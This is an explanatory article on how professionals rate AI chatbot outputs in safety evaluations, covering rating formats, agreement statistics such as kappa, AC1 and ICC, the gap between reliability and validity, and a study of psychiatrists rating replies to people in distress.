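# Expert ratings of model outputs in AI safety evaluations and their blind spots

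## How experts rate the outputs of AI models

In expert rating, a company or research group asks people with professional training in the relevant field (psychiatrists, physicians, biologists, teachers, engineers) to score text written by an artificial intelligence system. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn to write by training on huge amounts of text. They run chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers use the scores to train and compare models and to help decide whether a model is fit for release.

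For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to people in serious distress. It also includes an example reply, without a score, to a user who reports, many messages into a conversation, that aircraft are targeting them, stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. ChatGPT denies that any aircraft or outside force can do this, offers some calming exercises, suggests a friend or a mental health professional, and gives the number of an American crisis line.

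### From prompt to score

Expert ratings depend heavily on which conversations the experts are given. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one. The company therefore picks conversations in which it expects the model to fail, and warns that error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

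Researchers without access to real traffic write their own prompts. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) crossed three levels of clinical severity with three levels of directness, so a problem could be stated plainly or only hinted at. Four models each answered 90 prompts, which gave the study's three psychiatrists 360 replies to rate.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025), OpenAI's test of models on office work from 44 occupations, required the professionals who wrote its tasks to have at least four years of experience in their occupation and to go through an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Other people from the same occupations graded the outputs.

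Raters often practise together before they start, which researchers call calibration. The three psychiatrists spent 90 minutes discussing what each point on the scales meant and where they differed on practice replies. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), participants had to reach 80% agreement with expert ratings on practice items before they could continue. The fifteen counselling experts in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) had no calibration. More calibration is not clearly better. Jafari and colleagues warn that in longer sessions, raters who talk until they agree may record the group's opinion instead of their own.

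Organisers also try to hide which model wrote each output, because a model's reputation affects how people judge its outputs. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations of models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. The counselling experts saw only the labels Moon, Star and Sun. However, writing style can still reveal the model. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but conceded that graders might have guessed them, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

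### Four formats

The most familiar format is a scale from 1 to 5. Jafari and colleagues rated every reply on eight of these scales, with a written description for each point. Two scales covered safety (how severe a harm could be, and how likely). The other six covered quality, including correctness, empathy and "boundaries", or how clearly the reply states the limits of what a chatbot can do. A rater might give the aircraft reply 5 for empathy but 2 for boundaries because it never mentions that the user is talking to a program. Scales are quick to use and score each reply on its own, but one rater may give a 3 where another gives a 4.

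A rubric is a written list of criteria, with points attached, that a rater applies to each output. Yes-or-no criteria are meant to give raters less latitude. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presented a benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models) that uses such criteria to score responses to 1,215 synthetic conversations. OpenAI developed it with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two specialists independently wrote criteria for each conversation, a third reviewed them, and each good or bad behaviour carried between minus 10 and plus 10 points, depending on its clinical importance.

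Suppose the rubric for the aircraft conversation gives 8 points for directing the user to professional help, 7 for asking whether the user is in danger right now, and 5 for a calm tone, and deducts 10 for agreeing that aircraft are responsible. The printed reply earns the 8 and the 5 but not the 7. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier benchmark for general health questions, divides the points a reply earns by the maximum possible. By that method, the reply scores 13 out of 20, or 65%. If it had also agreed that aircraft are responsible, it would have scored 3 out of 20.

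In MentalHealthBench, a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, decides which criteria on a list each reply meets. The list draws on experts' knowledge, but no expert needs to read the replies. A reply therefore loses no points for a failure that nobody thought to put on the list.

In a third format, the rater chooses between two outputs. In GDPval, an expert reads a request, such as one for a report or a slide deck, and its reference files, then ranks two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work, one of them by a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The result is a win rate. Graders judged 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the test, to be as good as the professional's or better. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that raters often agree more when they choose between two replies than when they score each on a scale, because the task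 is simpler. But a choice is only relative, so if both replies to the man with the aircraft were dangerous, one would still win.

In the last format, experts try whole scenarios of their own instead of using fixed prompts. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company did this for its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 models, giving biology specialists a version of the model that answers any request, even a harmful one. In a survey, the specialists then scored how much the model could help an expert like themselves compared with a novice, and commented on where it gave real step-by-step help and where it gave only summaries. Evaluators call such help uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have.

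Anthropic has used a variant in which expert teams work with the model and other people judge what they produce. According to the company's account, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the commentator thezvi, graders scored the teams' written reports on feasibility and other criteria, and estimated how many working days it would take to reproduce each report without the model. Probing can turn up things that nobody thought to put in a rubric, but it is hard to repeat because the next specialist will try something else.

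### What becomes of the scores

Clinicians in OpenAI's project judged whether replies from the updated GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o were desirable or undesirable. GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in hard conversations about psychosis, mania and similar conditions (677 replies), 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm (630) and 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance on the chatbot (507). Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. These are the company's own figures, and the reductions are relative, so a 39% drop could take undesired replies from 50 in 100 to about 30, or from 5 in 100 to about 3.

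Averages can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026) identified 332 mental health conversations in HealthBench. Of these, 26.8% were about postpartum depression and 0.9%, or about three conversations, were about psychosis. A model could mishandle all three with little effect on its overall score.

Developers put expert ratings to several uses:

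- *Training data.* In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the chatbot towards replies that the second model scores highly. Small sets can matter here. Jafari and colleagues cite work in which about 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task.
- *Safety classifiers.* These are separate models that sort text into safe and unsafe. Llama Guard, from Meta, learned to do so from human labels.
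- *Benchmarks.* By June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example replies, and the company was turning their comments into rubrics. A separate panel of physicians compared models' answers with answers that other physicians had written, and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant higher.
- *System cards*, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has sections on HealthBench and MentalHealthBench alongside its sections on jailbreaks and hallucinations.
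- *Release decisions.* OpenAI counted the biologists' probing as part of its assessment before deploying ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Before it released ChatGPT for Clinicians, physicians tested 6,924 conversations and, by the company's account in Optometry Times (2026), rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate.

In most of these examples, the company that built the model also ran the test. Diario TI points out that OpenAI designed MentalHealthBench, chose the automated grader and published the results, so the scores are not an independent clinical validation.

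### Why ask experts at all

A program can check a sum or test whether code works, but much of what people want from a chatbot can't be checked that way, such as a good lesson plan or the right judgment about whether a frightened person needs reassurance or an ambulance. GDPval's graders weighed structure, style and relevance as well as correctness, and Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts over the automated grader they built.

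Experts can rate a model's outputs quickly, before release and without anyone getting hurt. The alternative is to wait and see what harm occurs, but that harm may be too rare to find. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the company's detectors make mistakes. If one message in 10,000 is a real emergency and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. The harm may also come late. One of the psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues observed that telling someone they are doing fine might feel supportive now and delay treatment for years. It would also be wrong to wait for some harms to happen, such as a novice following a chatbot's instructions to make a pathogen.

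### From automated grader to outcome

Four terms are useful for judging expert ratings. Reliability is how consistent a score is, for instance whether different raters give the same reply the same mark. Validity is whether a score supports the conclusion people draw from it. A proxy is a measure used in place of the thing of interest because it is cheaper or quicker to get. A downstream outcome is what happens after someone uses the output, such as whether a patient recovers, a pupil learns or an experiment works.

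Ratings can easily be reliable without being valid. Three raters who all reward politeness will agree closely, but their scores will reveal little about safety. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, arguing that fixing wrong labels or leaked test questions makes a benchmark more reliable, but that reliability was never the final goal. Establishing validity takes several kinds of evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) asks, among other things, whether a test covers everything it is meant to measure or only the easy part, and whether its scores correlate with an external criterion. If that criterion is a later result that was measured independently, the correlation is called predictive validity, which is the kind that matters most for a safety rating.

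Expert ratings sit in the middle of a chain of proxies:

automated grader → expert rating → use by a person → outcome

An automated grader is a language model that scores outputs in place of people, usually because it is cheaper. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives rough figures of $10 to $50 per thousand items for a model and $1,000 or more for people. Developers usually defend a grader by citing its agreement with experts. GDPval's grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. A grader that agrees closely with experts can still favor some models over others. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, the automated judge scored two families of models higher than the human raters did, by 0.33 points for OpenAI's GPT models but only 0.16 for Claude. That difference is enough to change the order of two models that people rate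 about equally.

The next link, from an expert's rating to what a person does with the output, has been checked much less. The text experts rate may even differ from the text people see, because most evaluators test models through the programming interface that developers use, while most people use an app. Transluce, a research group that ran simulated users in crisis against 77 model variants, needed privileged access from three companies to study the difference. Conversations also drift, and Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports a warning from Anthropic that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. The last link, from use to outcome, depends on the patient, the pupil or the laboratory as much as on the text. Evidence for one link does not carry over to the next. For example, a grader that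 matched expert ratings perfectly would also miss whatever the experts miss.

They miss a good deal, and mostly through no fault of their own. A psychiatrist who reads the aircraft reply on a screen cannot see:

- who the user is: age, history, culture, whether anyone else is in the house. Jafari and colleagues quote a rater who had to imagine the recipient and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do."
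- the posture, expression and long acquaintance that a clinician would go by in the consulting room
- where the conversation goes next, if the test stops after one reply
- what the user does afterwards, which might be to ring the crisis line, or close the window, or ask another chatbot that agrees about the aircraft
- whether the user is better or worse in six months
- what the same person would have done that night with no chatbot to write to.

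## Measuring agreement between raters, and why agreement is not validity

Researchers usually first check whether a second psychiatrist would give the same score, which is easier than finding out whether the score predicts what happens to a user. They can measure agreement with several statistics, and the same ratings can look excellent on one and poor on another.

### Percent agreement

Percent agreement is the share of outputs that two raters label the same way. It is easy to calculate and explain, which is probably why developers report it so often. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of automated graders, collected 13 studies that compared a grader with human experts. Agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

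Agreement rates depend on whom the grader has to match. In one study in the review, a grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

Chance agreement is a bigger problem. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives the example of two raters who each label 90% of items positive, independently of each other. They agree on 82% of the items, with both saying yes on 81% and both saying no on 1%. So two people who labelled 90% of replies safe at random, without reading any of them, could expect 82% agreement.

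### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Here a is the observed agreement, and e is the agreement expected by chance if each rater kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels independently of the other. With two labels, e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), where p and q are the shares of outputs that the two raters call safe. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when a equals e, and negative when a is less than e.

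The same percent agreement can correspond to very different kappas. The clinicians in OpenAI's project agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. If each of them had found half the replies desirable, kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. If each had found 80% desirable, it would be between 0.09 and 0.28.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three language models sort rubric criteria into factual, procedural and normative ones, and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. The models agreed 80% of the time, but most criteria were normative, so chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, and kappa was only about 0.43. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* cites another dataset with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. The review attributes the lower kappa to a dominant category, but that explanation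 doesn't seem necessary, since 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60 even when raters use two labels equally often.

Kappa changes with the mix of items being rated. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) therefore warn against comparing kappa values between studies, except in broad terms.

### When unsafe replies are rare

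Suppose two raters judge the same 100 replies:

| | B says safe | B says unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says safe | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| A says unsafe | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 92% of the replies. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, or nearly 89%. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29.

Many researchers think a statistic that turns 92% into 0.29 must be faulty. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* describes this as a paradox, and recommends a different statistic, AC1, when one label covers more than 60% of cases. The statistician Kilem Gwet devised AC1, and a chapter of his handbook on the website of AgreeStat presents it as a "paradox-resistant alternative" to kappa. Its formula has the same shape:

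AC1 = (a − γ) / (1 − γ), with γ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two raters' shares of safe labels. In the example γ is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113), or about 0.91.

The two statistics differ only in how they estimate chance agreement. Kappa's estimate is the agreement expected if both raters labeled every reply at random, each at their usual rate. Gwet instead imagines raters who are certain about most items and toss a fair coin for the rest. He takes a lopsided set of labels as a sign of few coin tosses, and his estimate of chance agreement can never exceed one half. This approach has some merit because most safe replies, such as a cake recipe, are obviously safe, so raters who agree on them are not guessing.

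Vach and Gerke object that γ is the wrong quantity. When both raters use the labels equally often, γ is the probability that independent raters would *disagree* (0.113 here, which is 1 − 0.887), so AC1 can be high even when the raters' labels are unrelated. If A and B had each labeled six replies unsafe at random, the expected kappa would be about 0, but AC1 would still be about 0.87. Vach and Gerke also consider two raters who each say yes 90% of the time and disagree as often as those rates allow. Kappa is then −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

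In safety work, kappa shows whether raters pick out the same replies as unsafe more often than chance would explain. AC1 is closer to percent agreement and shows whether two raters would give a typical reply the same label. But the typical reply is safe, and developers hire psychiatrists to find the unsafe ones. Kappa is therefore more useful than AC1 to a developer who wants to know whether raters can spot dangerous replies. The table itself is more useful still, because it shows that B agreed with A on two of the six replies that A called unsafe.

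However, the kappa of 0.29 is sensitive to single judgments because the raters agreed on only two unsafe replies. It would have been 0.42 if they had agreed that one of the eight disputed replies was unsafe, and 0.13 if they had disagreed about one of those two. A sample with more unsafe replies would make kappa more stable but would also change its value, since kappa depends on how common each label is.

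### Scales with more than two points

On a five-point scale, plain kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by luck)

With quadratic weights, the most common choice, the penalty is the square of the gap between ratings, so a one-point difference has a penalty of 1 and a four-point difference has a penalty of 16. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared an automated grader with the combined labels of five experts. On a five-level score, the two matched exactly only 66.7% of the time, but quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.84 because most disagreements were small. The experts' pairwise kappas ranged from 0.74 to 0.90.

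Choosing the weights means deciding which errors matter, and the usual quadratic weights may not suit a safety test. If a developer releases only replies that score 4 or more, the difference between a 3 and a 4 determines whether a reply is released, but quadratic weights give that difference very little weight.

Krippendorff's alpha also starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between scores that different raters gave the same output. Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two scores in the whole pool, regardless of rater or output. For numerical scores, disagreement is usually the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters and any kind of scale, and it can handle missing scores. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) describes alpha and Fleiss' kappa as the most flexible measures available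 for plain labels. In the example of the 100 replies, alpha is 0.29, the same as kappa.

An alpha of 0 means that raters agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers sometimes get this wrong. *Annotated tweet data of mixed Wolof-French for detecting obnoxious messages* gives the correct formula but describes 0 as total disagreement.

According to Geijer and colleagues, alpha's main weakness is that it does not separate systematic from random disagreement. Suppose rater A gives half of the replies a 4 and the other half a 5. Rater B agrees about which half is better but always scores two points lower, giving 2s and 3s. The squared difference between their scores for a reply is always 4, while two scores drawn at random from both raters' scores have an average squared difference of 2.5. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2.5, or −0.6, although the two raters rank the replies identically.

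If two raters' scores differ only by a constant, alpha is negative when that constant is more than twice the standard deviation of either rater's scores. So a negative alpha, such as the −0.203 that Jafari and colleagues found on one of their scales, does not necessarily mean that one rater's scores tended to rise where another's fell.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms of it. Two matter most for expert ratings:

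ICC(2,1) = V / (V + S + E)

ICC(2,k) = V / (V + (S + E)/k)

V is the variance between outputs, S is the variance from some raters being stricter than others, and E is the remaining variance, from causes such as lapses of attention or one rater's dislike of a particular reply. ICC(2,1) applies to a single rater's scores and ICC(2,k) to the average of k raters' scores. The 2 means that every rater scores every output and that the raters are treated as a sample from a larger population of similar people.

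Koo and Li recommend reporting the form of the intraclass correlation that matches how people will use the scores. If three physicians each rate a test set but only one physician later labels each training example, the single-rater figure is the relevant one. The figure for the average of the three ratings will nearly always be higher.

The ICC compares V with the error, so it falls when the outputs are more alike, even if the raters are as careful as before. Suppose the error variance (S + E) is 0.25 on a five-point scale. With a mixture of good and terrible replies, V might be 1.0, giving a single-rater ICC of 1.0/1.25 = 0.80. If the developer then fixes the terrible replies and V falls to 0.1, the ICC drops to 0.1/0.35 = 0.29. A low ICC can therefore reflect either rater error or similar outputs, and Koo and Li suggest testing at least 30 varied items and three raters. A researcher could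 also inflate the ICC by adding some absurdly bad replies that anyone would mark down.

The forms above measure absolute agreement, so they count a difference in strictness as error, while the consistency ICC leaves S out. For the raters who were always two points apart, the consistency ICC is 1 and ICC(2,1) is about 0.11. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends calculating both kinds, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute one indicates a systematic difference between raters. The consistency ICC is enough if the same raters only rank models against each other, but if a score below 3 blocks a release, strictness matters a great deal and the absolute ICC is needed.

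### What counts as good agreement

Researchers usually translate these numbers into words:

| Statistic | Whose cut-offs | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | Landis and Koch | up to 0.20 slight, 0.40 fair, 0.60 moderate, 0.80 substantial, above that almost perfect |
| Alpha | Krippendorff | below 0.67 unreliable, 0.67 to 0.80 acceptable, 0.80 or more good |
| ICC | Cicchetti | below 0.40 poor, 0.40 to 0.59 fair, 0.60 to 0.74 good, 0.75 or more excellent |
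| ICC | Koo and Li | below 0.50 poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good, above 0.90 excellent |

The cutoffs for labeling reliability are conventions. An ICC of 0.45 is fair on Cicchetti's scale but poor on Koo and Li's, and Koo and Li write that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch admitted their benchmarks were arbitrary, though they still recommended them as a guide.

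Landis and Koch's labels also don't transfer between statistics. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, which Gwet co-wrote, applied them to kappa and AC1 in a study of personality disorder diagnoses. One pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate", and an AC1 of 0.757, which is "substantial". Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should use the labels for AC1, because AC1 is so often higher than kappa on the same data.

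The uncertainty around an agreement coefficient can matter more than a label such as "moderate" or "strong". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests how well AI agents plan experiments, reports a correlation of 0.596 between two experts' model-level scores. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.264 to 0.913, so the data fit anything from mild disagreement to near-perfect agreement. The automated grader's correlation with the experts was at least as high, but the paper rightly does not treat this as a precise validation of the grader.

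### What averaging can and cannot fix

Averaging several raters makes scores more reliable, because their individual errors partly cancel. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the gain. If R is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

The formula follows from the two ICCs above, since averaging k raters leaves V unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had an overall single-rater ICC of 0.269. For the average of three raters, the formula gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525, matching the reported figure. The average of ten such psychiatrists would have a reliability of 0.79, so reaching 0.80 would take eleven.

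The calculation assumes that new raters resemble the old ones and that their errors are independent. Averaging does not cancel errors that raters share. Suppose that 20% of the variance in one expert's scores reflects how safe the replies are, 30% reflects a liking for warm, polite prose that all the experts share, and 50% is individual noise. One expert has a reliability of 0.50, because the shared liking counts as a real difference between replies. The average of eleven experts has a reliability of 0.92. But the correlation with actual safety rises only from 0.45 for one expert to 0.61 for eleven, and no number of experts can raise it above 0.63, because the average would still reflect the shared liking.

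Averaging also complicates comparisons between experts and automated graders. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), 16 human experts rated the same answers, and the average correlation between any two of them was only 0.158. The automated grader correlated much more strongly with the average of all 16. The paper concludes that the grader tracks the experts' collective opinion more consistently than any expert tracks another. This is true, but averaging had already removed most of the noise in the experts' ratings. A seventeenth expert, as erratic as the rest, would on average have a correlation of about 0.34 with the 16-expert average, more than double the figure for two individuals. A fairer test would correlate each expert with the average of the others and compare the grader's correlation with those figures. *What Users Cannot See* (2026),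 which compared graders with the average of two experts on emotional support, warns against concluding from such figures that the graders outperform the humans.

### Three kinds of validity

Reliability statistics compare scores only with other scores. Even a good ICC does not show whether raters are measuring one thing or a mixture of several, as NeoAcademic's *Computing Intraclass Correlations (ICC) as Estimates of Interrater Reliability in SPSS* (2011) points out. Showing that requires evidence of validity, which comes in three main kinds.

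Content validity is how well a rubric covers what it is meant to measure. The rubric for the conversation about hostile aircraft would cover less without the criterion on immediate danger. Experts can check coverage by reading the rubric before anyone scores a reply.

A score has construct validity if it measures the quality it is named after. A safety score should rise and fall with other measures of safety and stay the same when something irrelevant changes. If a researcher adds two sympathetic sentences to a dangerous reply and its safety score goes up, the score partly measures warmth.

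Predictive validity is how well scores forecast a later result. To test it, researchers score the replies, follow up with the people who received them, and correlate the scores with their outcomes. A score can have the other two kinds of validity and still lack this one. For example, raters may define empathy well and measure it accurately, but a reply's empathy may make no difference to whether the person recovers.

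*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) shows that automated graders can be consistent with one another but agree poorly with people. Three graders scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They gave different absolute scores but ranked the test's settings in the same order, so they looked dependable. Yet even the best grader had a correlation of only 0.33 with the average of three human annotators. The annotators could also agree with one another without accurately judging the quality of the legal reasoning, and a study of agreement cannot rule that out.

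### How noise weakens a correlation

When researchers do compare ratings with outcomes, noise in either measure makes the correlation smaller than it would otherwise be. If the errors are random and independent:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Suppose that what psychiatrists are trying to judge has a true correlation of 0.5 with recovery, and that the recovery questionnaire has a reliability of 0.70. With one psychiatrist at 0.269, the observed correlation would be about 0.22. With the average of three it would be 0.30, and with eleven 0.37.

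A weak correlation between ratings and outcomes can therefore occur even when experts are judging the right thing, because their ratings may be noisy or the outcome measure may be poor. A narrow range of outputs also weakens the correlation. If a company releases only highly rated replies, it cannot observe what happens after the low-rated ones, and the ratings will seem to predict outcomes less well than they do.

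Researchers can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed correlation by √(R₁ × R₂). *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2024) uses this correction to look for spurious correlations between human and model ratings of teaching. When reliabilities are low, the divisor is small and uncertain, and the corrected value can even exceed 1. The observed correlation may already be too high if the two measures share errors, for instance because the same clinician rates the reply and later judges the recovery. The corrected figure also describes a perfectly reliable rating, which nobody has, so a developer who relies on one noisy psychiatrist still gets the observed correlation of 0.22.

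### From grader to experts to outcomes

An automated grader can agree with experts who predict outcomes, yet fail to predict outcomes itself. The usual defence of these graders, that they agree with experts, assumes this doesn't happen. But if a grader's scores correlate 0.7 with the experts' ratings, and those ratings correlate 0.2 with outcomes, the correlation between the grader's scores and outcomes could still be zero or negative.

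We can see why by standardizing all three measures to mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between grader and experts is x, and the correlation between experts and outcomes is y.

1. Split the grader's score into a part that the expert rating predicts, which is x times the rating, and a remainder that has no correlation with the rating. The remainder has variance 1 − x².
2. Split the outcome in the same way. Its remainder has variance 1 − y².
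3. The predictable parts contribute xy to the correlation between grader and outcome.
4. The remainders contribute c√((1 − x²)(1 − y²)), where c is the correlation between the two remainders.

The correlation between grader and outcome is therefore:

z = xy + c√((1 − x²)(1 − y²))

Whatever the values of x and y, c can be anything from −1 to 1. With x = 0.7 and y = 0.2, the predictable part is 0.14 and the square root is 0.70, so z can lie anywhere from about −0.56 to 0.84.

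The same result follows from geometry. *Angles, triangle inequalities, correlation matrices and metric-preserving and subadditive functions* (2014) treats each correlation as the cosine of an angle, so that no angle can be larger than the sum of the other two. Correlations of 0.7 and 0.2 correspond to angles of about 45.6 and 78.5 degrees. The third angle must lie between their difference, 32.9 degrees, and their sum, 124.0 degrees, so the third correlation must lie between −0.56 and 0.84.

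When x and y are both positive, z is certain to be positive only if xy is greater than √((1 − x²)(1 − y²)). Squaring both sides and cancelling x²y² leaves a simple condition:

x² + y² > 1

In the example the sum is 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53, well short of 1. With experts at 0.2, the grader would have to correlate more than 0.98 with them before its own correlation with outcomes was sure to be positive. *Correlation is Not (Always) Transitive* gives a milder case, in which one correlation is 0.6 and the other must exceed 0.8. It also constructs data in which correlations of 0.68 and 0.70 go with a third of −0.05. The limits for some other pairs are:

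| Grader with experts | Experts with outcomes | Grader with outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.56 to 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.25 to 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.27 to 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.07 to 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.13 to 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 exactly |

The last row is a special case. *Analysis of a five-factor capital market model* (2022), a finance paper, notes that when two variables correlate perfectly, their correlations with any third variable must be identical. Work that only brings a grader closer to expert ratings therefore moves its correlation with the third variable towards the experts' own, which is 0.20.

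Baseball provides a real example of two positive correlations that don't imply a third. Good Morning America retells it from a 2001 article by Langford, Schwertman and Owens about New York Yankees batters. Players who hit more triples tended to have more hits overall, and players with more hits tended to have more home runs, but triples and home runs did not go together. A plausible explanation is that triples depend on speed and home runs on strength. Speed and strength each add to a player's hits, but the same player rarely has both.

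The wide range is not a reason to assume the worst, because *When is correlation transitive?* points out that two positive correlations tend to come with a positive third when nothing else is known about the variables. If the remainders are only noise, c is 0 and z is 0.14. Even then, the product rule can fail when the relationships are not linear. *Qualitative Evaluation of Associations by the Transitivity of the Association Signs* (2014) constructs cases in which the middle variable accounts for the whole link between the other two, but the sign of the correlation does not carry over. c can also be positive. If the experts are noisy, the grader might pick up real quality that their ratings missed, and predict outcomes better than they do.

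But with these numbers, a c of only −0.2 brings z down to zero. Suppose the grader scores confident, complete answers a little higher than the experts do, and people who receive such answers are a little less likely to see a doctor. The grader's scores would then be useless for predicting recovery, even though their correlation with the experts' ratings stayed at 0.7.

The limits also assume that both correlations describe the same kind of outputs and users, but x and y often come from different studies. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, calculate how strong two correlations must be to guarantee a given level of the third, and consider what this implies for variables measured in different studies. If a grader's 0.7 comes from exam-style questions and the experts' 0.2 comes from patients at a clinic, even the range from −0.56 to 0.84 may not hold. To learn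 c, someone has to follow up a sample of the outputs the grader scored.

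## Psychiatrists rating chatbot replies to people in distress

Evaluators depend heavily on clinicians' judgment of whether a reply to someone in distress was a good one, because no blood test or scan can show this. Studies of how much clinicians agree on these replies have found anything from almost no agreement to coefficients of about 0.8.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari and colleagues report the lowest figures. Their prompts covered suicidal thoughts, self-harm, hopelessness, psychosis, mania, anxiety, substance use, obsessive behaviour, eating disorders and ADHD. The raters judged replies from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 without knowing which model had written each one.

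The team chose three psychiatrists with different backgrounds. Rater A treated children and adolescents and had four years of experience. Rater B treated adults and had thirteen years. Rater C treated both, had eight years, and took a cultural approach to psychiatry. After the 90-minute calibration session, each rated all 360 replies on all eight scales, giving 8,640 scores.

| Scale | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | A's average | B's average | C's average |
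|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
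| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) are below 0.40, which is poor reliability on Cicchetti's scale. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICCs to between 0.223 for boundaries and 0.556 for active listening.

Jafari and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction of the two harm scales. In the rubric, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. In the results, however, they treat high scores as signs of more harm, and conclude that C found the replies both more dangerous and less therapeutic than the other psychiatrists did. If C followed the rubric, C found the replies safer than the others did. The rubric's direction is far more plausible, since the reverse would mean that all three psychiatrists thought a typical reply could do grave damage.

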